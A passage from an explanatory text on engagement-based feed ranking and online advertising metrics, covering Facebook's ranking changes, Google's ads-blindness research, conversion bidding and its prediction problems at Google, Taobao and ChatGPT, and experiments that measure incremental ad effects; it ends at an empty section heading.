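Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Comments counted for more than likes on the reasoning that they take more effort and so show that the post meant more, but people also put that effort into angry comments. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his site's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing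 about race. If each counted as significant, together they were worth 480,000 likes before any multiplier.

Facebook got some of what it wanted. Time spent fell, as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. In an experiment that kept some users on the old ranking, the new one raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, although improving it was the stated reason for the change.

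Publishers and political parties changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook (BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018), and politics was getting angrier for other reasons too. But Facebook's own data scientists agreed that the ranking had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

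The experiment on users couldn't have detected this kind of harm. A party writes the same posts for everyone, so when its posts turn negative, users on the old ranking see more negative posts too. Comparing the two groups shows which of the available posts the ranking selects, but misses most of the change in the posts themselves. Cunningham and colleagues note that long-running tests of engagement ranking at other platforms have the same gap, because they measured effects on viewers but not on the people who make the content.

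Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of reshares. The company removed it for political and health content in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false material. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg declined to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions (MSI), the measure Facebook had introduced to protect its users.

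Facebook once gave an angry emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall.

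### Users who learn to ignore ads

Facebook's measures against clickbait and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos both looked bad at first and good later, perhaps partly because people learn from what a platform shows them. Upworthy's readers might have been learning too. Its later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new.

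Google measured this kind of learning directly, in ads on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call it ads blindness when users become less willing to click on ads and sightedness when they become more willing. This learning is hard to separate from the immediate effect of a change. If one group sees more ads than another, the groups will click differently on the first day, before anyone has learned anything, and that difference also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system.

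The researchers solved this by stopping the treatment and continuing to observe both groups. Suppose group B sees extra ads for three months while group A sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. Any remaining difference must come from what group B learned during those months. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the extra ads to a new random group every day, drawn from people who normally saw the standard page. On any given day, the long-term group and the new group saw the same ads, so the difference between them was again due to learning.

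Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the gap grew quickly at first and then levelled off. An exponential curve described it reasonably well. Writing $c_0$ for users' initial readiness to click on an ad and $\delta$ for the proportion by which it eventually changes,

$$c(t) = c_0\left[1 + \delta\left(1 - e^{-\kappa t}\right)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the speed of learning. The same speed fitted all ten changes.

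A short test can therefore give the wrong answer about how many ads to show, even if no one is unhappy with the extra ads on the first day. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 8% at first, but users eventually become 10% less willing to click, and half of that drop happens in the first two months. After two weeks, only about 15% of the drop has happened and revenue is still up 6%. In the long run, revenue is $1.08 \times 0.90 = 0.97$ times its original level, a loss of 3%.

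Google acted on such results by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business. In 2011 it had already changed the auction so that an ad's ranking took account of the long-term effect of showing it, which the bid and the predicted click-through rate had left out, and gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the learning, and that quality included both the ad's relevance and its landing page. A bad landing page therefore reduces later clicks on other advertisers' ads, because people learn from it that ads aren't worth opening.

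All three researchers worked on Google's search ads, and the best number of ads will differ elsewhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of ads raised time on Facebook by only 6%, so users seem to put up with a lot of advertising there. Untargeted ads, however, sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement. Time on a site differs from willingness to click on its ads, but in both studies it mattered a good deal whether the ads suited their viewers.

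### What users do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. A feed ranked by engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent, relies on revealed preferences. These will differ from stated preferences if people click on things they would rather not see.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first tweets that the ranking on Twitter, now called X, would have shown users with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected ten tweets of each kind for each user. Participants rated all their tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

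The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
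| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by engagement ranking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply works against its users. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets it selected.

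Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side fell, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot without extra exposure to the reader's own side. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets and might do better. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats, and the study recorded their feeds at a single moment.

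Platforms still have reason to use engagement when ranking posts. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to mostly chronological feeds for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%. But the usual feeds also used measures of quality, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

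The same review suggests that engagement is least reliable at the extremes. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world", and more likely to call it "bad for the world", if it was among the 1% or 2% with the widest reach. This is roughly what we would expect if the largest scores are mostly error. Facebook also found that comments which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those popular with only one side.

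Asking users about posts, or letting them object, can help even when few users respond. Facebook's users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook used signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, users' ratings of whether posts were "worth your time" improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

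Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Answers to broader questions, about satisfaction with the platform or with life, rarely changed enough for an experiment to detect. Even large changes to ranking typically shifted these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

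## How bidding for conversions works

A shop can judge whether a click was worth paying for by a later event, or conversion, such as a purchase, which a news feed mostly lacks. In September 2007 Google launched the Conversion Optimizer. Advertisers set the most they would pay for a conversion, and the tool used this limit to calculate a new bid per click in each auction.

Google was also testing a simpler arrangement called Pay-Per-Action, in which advertisers paid only when someone bought something or signed up. Those ads ran only in certain places on other companies' websites, while the Conversion Optimizer also covered Google's search results. By the summer of 2009, advertisers were spending about $1 billion a year through the Conversion Optimizer, according to Google's *Leave the math to us* (2009).

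### From a price per sale to a bid per click

Let $T$ be the price the advertiser will pay for a conversion and $q$ the probability that a click leads to one. It takes $1/q$ clicks on average to get a conversion, so a shop that pays $b$ per click spends $b/q$ per conversion. Setting that equal to $T$ gives the click bid:

$$b = T\,q$$

If $p$ is the probability that the person clicks at all, one impression is worth

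$$p\,b = p\,q\,T$$

This is the ranking score from Varian's click auction, the bid times the click-through rate, except that the bid is calculated from a prediction. Google could therefore keep its auction and change only how the bid was set.

Suppose two advertisers will each pay $20 for a conversion. People click on ad A four times as often as on ad B, but those who click on B are eight times as likely to buy.

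| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Conversions per click | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score per 1,000 impressions if both bid $0.40 a click | $8 | $2 |
| Click bid implied by $20 per conversion | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Score per 1,000 impressions with those bids | $2 | $4 |
| Expected conversions per 1,000 impressions | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If A and B bid the same amount per click, A wins, although B would sell twice as much from the same space. B wins if they bid for conversions instead, and pays the minimum needed to stay ahead of A, which is 40 cents a click. At 25 clicks per sale, that is $10 a sale, half of what B was willing to pay. The platform earns $2 per 1,000 impressions either way, but those impressions produce five clicks under conversion bidding instead of 20.

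The formula also changes what a single advertiser bids from one search to the next. The boot shop bid 80 cents because a sale was worth $16 and one in twenty people who clicked bought a pair. If one in ten people who click after searching for "waterproof walking boots" buy a pair, the shop should bid $1.60 for that search. If only one in a hundred do so after searching for "boots", it should bid 16 cents. In 2009, Google gave the example of a shoe shop that doesn't ship abroad. The system would stop buying clicks from outside the United States once those clicks had failed to produce sales, and it might bid more for searches containing "cheap" if the shop's prices were low.

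The advertiser still pays for clicks, so it bears the cost of a wrong prediction. If the true conversion rate is half the predicted one, each sale costs twice as much as planned. Google warned from the start that costs could exceed the advertiser's maximum. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* how Facebook, which billed by the impression, converted a bid for a click or some other action into an equivalent price per impression. They add that this method encourages advertisers to report what people do after seeing an ad, because the system uses the reports to improve the bids.

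Google later let advertisers set a target cost per conversion instead of a maximum. The target is an average, so some conversions can cost more. With a maximum of $20, Ad B got sales at $10 each. With a target of $20, the system could keep raising B's bids and buy sales at $25 or $30, as long as cheaper sales kept the average at $20. B would sell more, but if a sale is worth only $20 to the advertiser, the advertiser would lose money on each sale that cost more than that.

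### A live test at Taobao

Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Taobao, published one of the more detailed tests of this kind of bidding. Taobao's sellers still set their own bids per click, and the system adjusted those bids for each page view. If the predicted conversion rate was 20% above the ad's average, the system could raise the bid by up to 20% without lowering the seller's expected return. It never moved a bid more than 40% either way. Within those limits, it favoured ads with a high expected sales value (the chance of a purchase multiplied by the price).

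For a week in August 2016, Taobao used the new bids for a random 30% of its traffic and the old fixed bids for another 30%.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Click-through rate | −1.3% |
| Conversions per click | +5.2% |
| Sales value per 1,000 impressions | +8.9% |
| Taobao's ad revenue per 1,000 impressions | +6.6% |
| Sellers' sales per unit of ad spending | +2.1% |

The change would have looked like a small failure if judged by click-through rate. The gain in revenue matters too, because a platform has little reason to adopt a system that helps advertisers at its own expense. In a simulation, the researchers tried ranking ads by click probability times conversion probability times the seller's ordinary click bid. Sales value rose 23.6%, but Taobao's revenue fell 17.7%, and the company didn't use that version.

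The simulation probably overstated how well all the strategies that relied on the predictions would perform, because it used those same predictions in place of customers' actual behaviour. The strategy Taobao chose raised sales value by 14.1% in simulation and 8.9% in the live test, though the two covered different dates. The live result is much better evidence, but Taobao is an unusually easy case because people see the ad, click and buy on the same site, so Taobao can record the purchases itself.

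### Too few sales to learn from

The usual way to predict $q$ is to take the impressions that people clicked, label each with a 1 if a conversion followed and a 0 if not, and train a model on the labels. Usually, few of the labels are 1s. In a public sample of Taobao data released with *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), 84 million impressions led to 3.4 million clicks and only 18,000 purchases, about one purchase for every 190 clicks.

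Google at first required a campaign to have had at least 300 conversions in the previous 30 days. At two sales per 1,000 impressions, the boot shop would have needed 150,000 impressions a month to qualify. Google later lowered the minimum to 15 conversions, which would take the shop 7,500 impressions. Chance typically moves a count of 300 by about 6% and a count of 15 by about 26%, so an advertiser near the lower minimum can't learn much from its sales alone.

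The remedy is to borrow from other advertisers. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that a campaign with little or no data starts from conversion rates for similar searches elsewhere, and that the system then adjusts them as the campaign's own results come in. In a simple version of this, the system might start from a typical rate of 2% and give it as much weight as 500 clicks, which is equivalent to 10 sales. If the shop's first 100 clicks then bring five sales, the new estimate is

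$$\frac{10 + 5}{500 + 100} = 2.5\%$$

The shop's own rate so far is 5%, but five sales could easily be luck. With several thousand clicks, its own results would count for much more than the starting figure.

Borrowing works less well when advertisers count different things. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, by Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) at Google, gives the examples of a taxi app that counts a customer's first ride and a puzzle game that counts players who reach level 20. The conversion rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other, and the system can't predict how a new advertiser will define a conversion.

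Errors also do more damage in an auction than they would in a forecast. An ad whose conversion rate the model has overestimated will bid too much and win too often, so the winning ads will tend to be ones with errors in their favour. This is the same selection for lucky errors that makes a proxy's top scores unreliable. At Taobao the highest predictions were indeed the most exaggerated, and Zhu and colleagues shrank any prediction above a threshold $t$ of 1.2%:

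$$q' = t\left(1 + \log\frac{q}{t}\right)$$

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 4% becomes about 2.6%, which would reduce ad B's click bid from 80 cents to 53.

### Sales that arrive late

The man with the boots bought them two days after he clicked. If the system had trained on his click the next morning, it would have labelled him as someone who didn't buy. Badanidiyuru and colleagues report that advertisers on Google can choose to count conversions for as little as two hours or as long as 90 days after a click. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) reports that in a public dataset from the ad company Criteo, about 59% of conversions came within the first day and the rest over the following weeks.

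A model trained only on first-day results from such data would underpredict conversions by about 41%, cutting ad B's click bid from 80 cents to 47. If all of A's sales came on the first day but fewer than half of B's did, B would lose an auction it should win. The error favours ads for things people buy quickly. A travel company would bid too little compared with a pizza delivery service, even if its clicks were worth more.

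The system could instead wait a month for every sale to arrive, but then it would be bidding on last month's customers and prices. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed predicting the delay as well as the sale. Suppose that people who are going to buy do so at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the average delay is $1/\lambda$. The probability that someone who clicked $a$ days ago hasn't bought yet is then

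$$1 - q + q\,e^{-\lambda a}$$

The first part, $1-q$, covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. Training fits $q$ and $\lambda$ together, using each click's age. With a conversion rate of 4% and an average delay of five days, someone who hasn't bought a day after clicking still has a 3.3% chance of doing so. That is close to the original 4%, so the lack of a sale after one day is very weak evidence that the person won't buy. After 30 days the chance is about one in ten thousand, and the model can safely treat the click as a failure.

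Badanidiyuru and colleagues found that the delays between click and purchase for an individual advertiser may not follow any standard curve. In their setting, one click can also lead to several purchases. Their method makes no assumption about the curve. For a click that is a week old, it adds the conversions recorded so far to a prediction of those still to come, which it learns from older clicks. It then trains the main model on the sum.

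They tested this on ads for apps and measured how much each method reduced prediction error compared with a model that waited for complete data. A model that ignored the delay and trained on results less than a day old reduced the error by 6.6%. Their method reduced it by 8.6%, and a hypothetical model that knew every future conversion immediately reduced it by 9.1%. So even very incomplete data gave better predictions than complete but old data. The model that ignored the delay still predicted too few conversions, which matters in bidding because a prediction that is too low makes the bid too low.

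Google's current bidding tools also allow for the delay between a click and a sale. They give less weight to recent clicks for car dealers and travel companies than for clothes shops and food delivery. Google tells advertisers to leave out the most recent days when judging a campaign, since some of the sales from those days' clicks haven't come in yet.

### Learning only from people who click

Training on clicks alone fits the definition of $q$ as the chance of a sale after a click, but it leaves the model with little data on people who hardly ever click on a given sort of ad. The system still needs a value of $q$ for every ad it might show them. Suppose three teenagers have clicked on an ad for stairlifts and one of them bought a stairlift for his grandmother. The system may then bid heavily to show the ad to other teenagers because of that one sale. Ma and colleagues call the general problem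 sample selection bias, and point out that it would disappear if people of every kind sometimes clicked and the system had enough data on all of them.

Their solution, the Entire Space Multi-task Model or ESMM, uses every impression. One part of the model predicts the chance of a click, $p$, and another predicts $q$. For each impression $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the person clicked and $z_i$ be 1 if the person bought. Training minimises

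$$\sum_i \ell(y_i,\, p_i) + \sum_i \ell(y_i z_i,\, p_i q_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor prediction. The first sum compares $p$ with the clicks. The second compares the product $pq$ with the purchases that followed a click, and since it runs over all impressions, $q$ has to make sense for people who didn't click too. It would be simpler to estimate the two probabilities separately and divide one by the other, but $p$ is so small that dividing by it makes the result unstable and can even push $q$ above 100%.

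The two parts also share their descriptions of users and products, which contain most of the model's adjustable numbers. Plentiful clicks can therefore help fit the descriptions used to predict the rare purchases. This relies less on clicks than treating them as the goal would, and it resembles Bastani's method of combining clicks with hotel bookings.

On the public Taobao data, ESMM raised AUC from 0.660 to 0.686 for predicting purchases after a click, and from 0.621 to 0.653 for predicting purchases across all impressions. Most of the improvement remained when the two parts didn't share their descriptions. The tests used past records from Taobao's product recommendations. A higher AUC means better ranking, but that doesn't guarantee better bids, because a model can rank every ad correctly and still predict twice as many sales as there will be.

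*An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien and Liu, 2021) compared several such designs on mobile app ads at Twitter. The designs gained about equally from the click data, so ESMM's particular design may matter less than having click data to learn from.

ESMM also assumes that every purchase follows a click, which is true of purchases inside Taobao's recommendation pages but not of someone who sees a banner and visits the shop a week later. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, predict conversions directly from impressions and deal with delay at the same time. Their model estimates the chance of a conversion in each of several periods, given that none has happened before. If these chances are $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_B$, the chance of a conversion at any time is

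$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{B}(1-h_j)$$

If the chance of a conversion is 3% on the first day, 1% in the rest of the week and 0.5% in the rest of the month, the total chance is about 4.5%. The model can start learning from the first day's results as soon as that day ends, and signs of engagement help to make up for the shortage of conversions. The model did 21.5% better than ESMM on a measure of prediction error, but only matched an existing method designed for delayed conversions.

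### Bidding on what a purchase is worth

A target cost per conversion treats all conversions alike. Suppose the boot shop sells boots for $100 and laces for $5, and sets a target of $20 per sale. If 4% of clicks from searches for boots lead to a sale, it bids 80 cents per click. If 10% of clicks from searches for laces lead to a sale, it bids $2 per click, even though each click brings in only 50 cents of sales on average.

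Advertisers can avoid this by reporting the value of each purchase and setting a target for return on ad spending, or ROAS. If $V$ is the value of whatever the person buys, counting no purchase as zero, and $R$ is the sales the advertiser wants for each dollar of advertising, the click bid becomes

$$b = \frac{E[V \mid \text{click}]}{R}$$

With a target of $5 in sales per dollar, the bid stays at 80 cents for a boot search and drops to 10 cents for a lace search. Google offers both kinds of target, called Target CPA and Target ROAS, and versions that aim for as many conversions or as much sales value as the budget allows. If the shop is willing to report its profit, the value can be profit instead of sales, which would be closer to what the shop cares about.

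A test at Taobao shows how much this can matter. Before the Double Eleven sales in November 2016, sellers wanted shoppers to fill their carts in advance, so Zhu and colleagues changed the system's goal from sales value to products added to carts. Cart additions rose by 15.6% and conversions per click by 21.1%, but sales value per 1,000 impressions rose by only 0.3%. Since clicks fell by only 2.9%, the average purchase must have become about 15% cheaper. The change would have looked like a large success to anyone counting purchases, but sellers as a group took in almost no more money, and Taobao's ad revenue fell by 6.1%.

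A conversion's value can also change after the sale. A customer may return the boots, or the shop may discover that someone paid with a stolen card. Badanidiyuru and colleagues suggest recording +1 when the conversion happens and −1 when the advertiser cancels it, and predicting the two separately. The same approach works for amounts of money.

Automated bidding still relies on the near future resembling the recent past. A shop that plans a weekend sale may know that its conversion rate is about to rise by half, but its records don't show that yet. Google lets advertisers enter the expected increase by hand, which raises their bids before the extra purchases begin.

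### Ads in ChatGPT, February to November 2026

OpenAI began moving through the same stages on 9 February 2026, when it started testing ads in the United States, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* explained that OpenAI sold ads by the impression first because this was easier to set up and needed no system for tracking clicks. Around 20 April, Digiday reported that advertisers in the test could bid $3 to $5 a click. By then, the price of 1,000 impressions had fallen from $60 to as little as $25. OpenAI publicly announced payment per click on 5 May.

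The start of conversion bidding is harder to date. OpenAI told advertisers that the rollout would begin in early June, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns*, but AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) still listed conversion bidding as a new feature on 3 August. AdNews also called it standard on Google and Meta. MediaPost repeated a description of the new campaigns as charging advertisers only when someone buys, but OpenAI's documentation contradicts this.

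*ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (Rijo, 21 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun preselecting a setting called "Maximize results" for eligible advertisers. The setting tries to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows, but doesn't guarantee any particular cost for them (OpenAI, *Maximize results bid strategy*). By the end of August, most campaigns used either payment per click or bidding for outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI didn't give separate figures, so the share that aimed at conversions could have been small.

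For advertisers who aim at conversions, OpenAI's help page now recommends paying by the impression and states flatly, "Selecting Clicks will lower your conversions." The reason it gives is that people may see an ad, leave, and buy later without clicking. A campaign that pays by the click aims only at purchases that follow a click. If $r$ is the chance that someone who sees the ad and doesn't click will buy anyway, the full chance of a purchase after an impression is

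$$pq + (1-p)\,r$$

For ad B, $pq$ is 0.02%. If $r$ is only 0.01%, including it raises the value of 1,000 impressions from $4 to about $6. So a small effect on people who don't click could matter a great deal, because there are so many of them. But OpenAI gives no figures to support its warning. Some of the extra conversions come from counting more kinds of purchase, and $r$ also includes people who would have bought without seeing the ad. When advertisers pay by the impression, OpenAI also earns money from ads that nobody clicks.

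The same page advises advertisers to pick an event that happens often enough, because "events that happen too rarely can make performance harder to evaluate." A company that sells a few expensive machines a year might have to optimise for enquiries instead of sales, much as the banner experiments used site visits in place of purchases. OpenAI allows only one event per campaign, and the advertiser can't change it later.

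OpenAI changed the bid controls again on 9 November (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*). New conversion campaigns now use a target cost per conversion instead of a maximum bid, and new click campaigns use a target cost per click. Older campaigns can keep their maximum bids until 1 January 2027. An advertiser who enters the old maximum as the new target could pay more, because OpenAI will treat that figure as an average to aim for.

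OpenAI recommended basing the target on recent actual costs. It also told advertisers to check their tracking, because missing conversion data can reduce how often their ads appear. If ad B's website didn't report half of its sales, the system would predict a conversion rate of 2% instead of 4%, and B's score would drop from $4 to $2 per 1,000 impressions, the same as A's.

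## Sales that would have happened anyway

Even with complete tracking, the owner of ad B would know only how many people bought after seeing the ad, not how many bought because of it. Someone who already plans to buy boots on Saturday may see an ad on Friday and click it because it is the quickest way to the shop. The shop records a conversion and pays for the click, although it would have made the sale anyway.

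An incremental conversion is one that wouldn't have happened without the ad. For a person with characteristics $x$, the ad raises the chance of a purchase by

$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{ad}, x) - P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{no ad}, x)$$

The advertiser wants this difference to be large. Ordinary conversion bidding looks for people with a high first term and ignores the second.

Suppose the boot shop can spend $60 to show its ad to either 1,000 returning shoppers or 1,000 people who have never bought from it. Of the returning shoppers, 5% buy if they see the ad and 4.8% buy if they don't. Of the new people, 1% buy if they see the ad and 0.4% buy if they don't.

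| | Returning shoppers | New prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales with the ad | 50 | 10 |
| Sales without the ad | 48 | 4 |
| Sales the ad caused | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per recorded sale | $1.20 | $6 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $30 | $10 |

A system that bids for conversions will value a returning shopper five times as highly as a new one. But the shop makes $16 on a pair of boots, so it loses $28 by advertising to returning shoppers and gains $36 by advertising to new ones. The shop should pay at most 3.2 cents to reach a returning shopper ($16 times 0.2%) and 9.6 cents to reach a new one.

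Click data can't show how many people would have bought without seeing the ad, because everyone who clicked saw it. Comparing clickers with non-clickers doesn't help either, since both groups saw the ad and the clickers include people who already intended to buy. Estimating the sales that would have happened without the ad requires data on people who could have seen it but didn't, preferably by chance.

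### eBay turns off its search ads

eBay created such a group by turning its ads off. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report what happened when the company stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name. Someone who types "eBay shoes" is probably going to eBay anyway, and the site normally appears in the unpaid results too. Of the clicks that eBay gave up, 99.5% reached it through unpaid links instead. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit, although any count of sales per click would have made them look excellent.

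For searches that didn't mention eBay, the researchers ran a geographic test. They switched the ads off in some of the 210 US media markets, left them on in others, and compared how sales changed. This kind of test doesn't require tracking individuals, so it also suits television ads and sales in physical shops. Its weakness is that it compares at most 210 markets rather than millions of people, so local events in a few big cities can hide a modest effect.

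The ads brought in purchases from new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on ads clicked by frequent customers, who bought just as much without them, so the average return was negative. Blake and colleagues found that the true returns were a fraction of those estimated without an experiment.

Few advertisers are as well known as eBay. A new boot shop may not appear in the unpaid search results, so it could lose most of the visitors its ads bring in if it switched them off.

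### Trials and estimates at Facebook

A platform whose users log in can randomise people instead of places. Facebook's version is called a conversion lift test. The advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook randomly assigns each person in it to a test group or a control group (the holdout). Whenever the advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead, so the control group sees what it would have seen without the campaign. Code on the advertiser's website records purchases by both groups, whether or not the buyer clicked an ad.

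Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 of these trials from 2015 to check the cheaper methods that most advertisers rely on. One trial covered a retailer's two-week campaign and 25.5 million people. In the test group 0.045% bought something online, against 0.033% in the control group. (The paper rescales these rates to protect the retailer, which doesn't affect the ratios.) Only 37% of the test group actually saw an ad, because some people didn't log in and other ads won some of the auctions. Those who saw nothing can't have responded, so the whole difference belongs to the 37%:

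$$\frac{0.045 - 0.033}{0.37} \approx 0.033 \text{ percentage points}$$

People who saw the ad bought at a rate of 0.079%, and would have bought at about 0.046% without it (both rates are rounded). The ad raised their purchases by 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%.

An advertiser without a control group might compare the people who saw the ad with those in the same audience who didn't. Those who didn't see it bought at a rate of 0.025%, so the ad would appear to have raised purchases by 216%. (The 316% printed in the paper is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) Most of this apparent effect comes from differences between the two groups. People who use Facebook more see more ads, and the ad system targets likely buyers.

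Statisticians try to remove this bias by comparing viewers with non-viewers who are similar in characteristics such as age, sex, location and online habits. In this campaign, the best of these corrections was almost exactly right. In another, people who saw the ad bought 40 times as often as those who didn't. The true increase, measured by the trial, was 2.4%, but the most accurate correction still gave 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the audience had seen that ad, so the system could be very selective in picking out people who were about to buy. For half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. They were usually too high, but in one case most of the methods indicated that an ad had put people off buying, when the trial showed a small increase.

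More data and better algorithms didn't solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 663 Facebook trials, more than 5,000 characteristics of users and campaigns, and deep learning. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase in the trials was 6% and the median error in the estimates was 62 percentage points. The estimates were somewhat better for ads aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because fewer of the new customers would have bought anyway. They attribute the errors more to missing data than to the methods, since platforms don't keep the details of each auction that would explain why one person saw an ad and another didn't.

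### How large a trial has to be

Randomising removes the bias but not the noise. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 trials in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. The records were unusually good and included purchases in shops, but most of the trials were still too small to show whether the ads had paid for themselves.

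Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. People spent an average of $7 with the retailer over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. If half of each sale is profit, the ads have to raise sales by 28 cents a person to break even and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. With $n$ people in each group, the expected size of the effect compared with its standard error is

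$$t = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} \times \frac{\text{effect on sales}}{\text{standard deviation of sales}}$$

A trial is reliable when $t$ reaches about 3. With a million people in each group and an effect of 35 cents, $t$ is 3.3, so the retailer can be fairly confident that the ads did something. It is harder to tell whether they were worth the money, because the retailer has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. This 7-cent difference is a fifth the size of the 35-cent effect, so detecting it with the same confidence takes 25 times as many people. For $t$ to reach 3, the retailer would need about 21 million people in each group.

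Only three of the 25 trials could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail trial would have had to be 61 times as large to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The median trial for the financial firms, which earn a great deal from very few new customers, would have had to be 1,241 times as large.

Small trials can also mislead an advertiser who acts only on statistically significant results. With 100,000 people in each group, the same 35-cent effect gives a $t$ of about 1.04, and $t$ usually needs to reach 1.65 to count as significant. Any trial that reaches 1.65 has overestimated the effect by at least 59%. An advertiser who runs many small trials and keeps only the significant results is again selecting for overestimates due to chance.

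The same figures show why estimates made without an experiment are so inaccurate. If the ad system happens to choose people who would have spent 5% more than average without the ad, they will spend 35 cents more than average even if the ad does nothing.

Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, which have fewer existing sales to obscure the effect. One of the 15 Facebook campaigns raised purchases among people who saw the ad by about 450%, an effect large enough to detect without an enormous trial.

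A holdout also costs sales if the ad works. If the boot shop withheld its ad from a tenth of its new prospects, it would lose a tenth of the sales that the ad would have caused among them. In some older tests, advertisers also had to pay to show the control group public service announcements, an expense that Facebook's runner-up method avoids. According to Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016), the reasons firms avoided experiments included wasted advertising opportunities, technical limits and a belief that other methods made experiments unnecessary. On sites where people don't log in, a test may assign browsers instead of people. Someone's phone can then be in the test group and their laptop in the control group, which makes the ad look less effective than it is.

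### How advertisers and ad sellers collect credit

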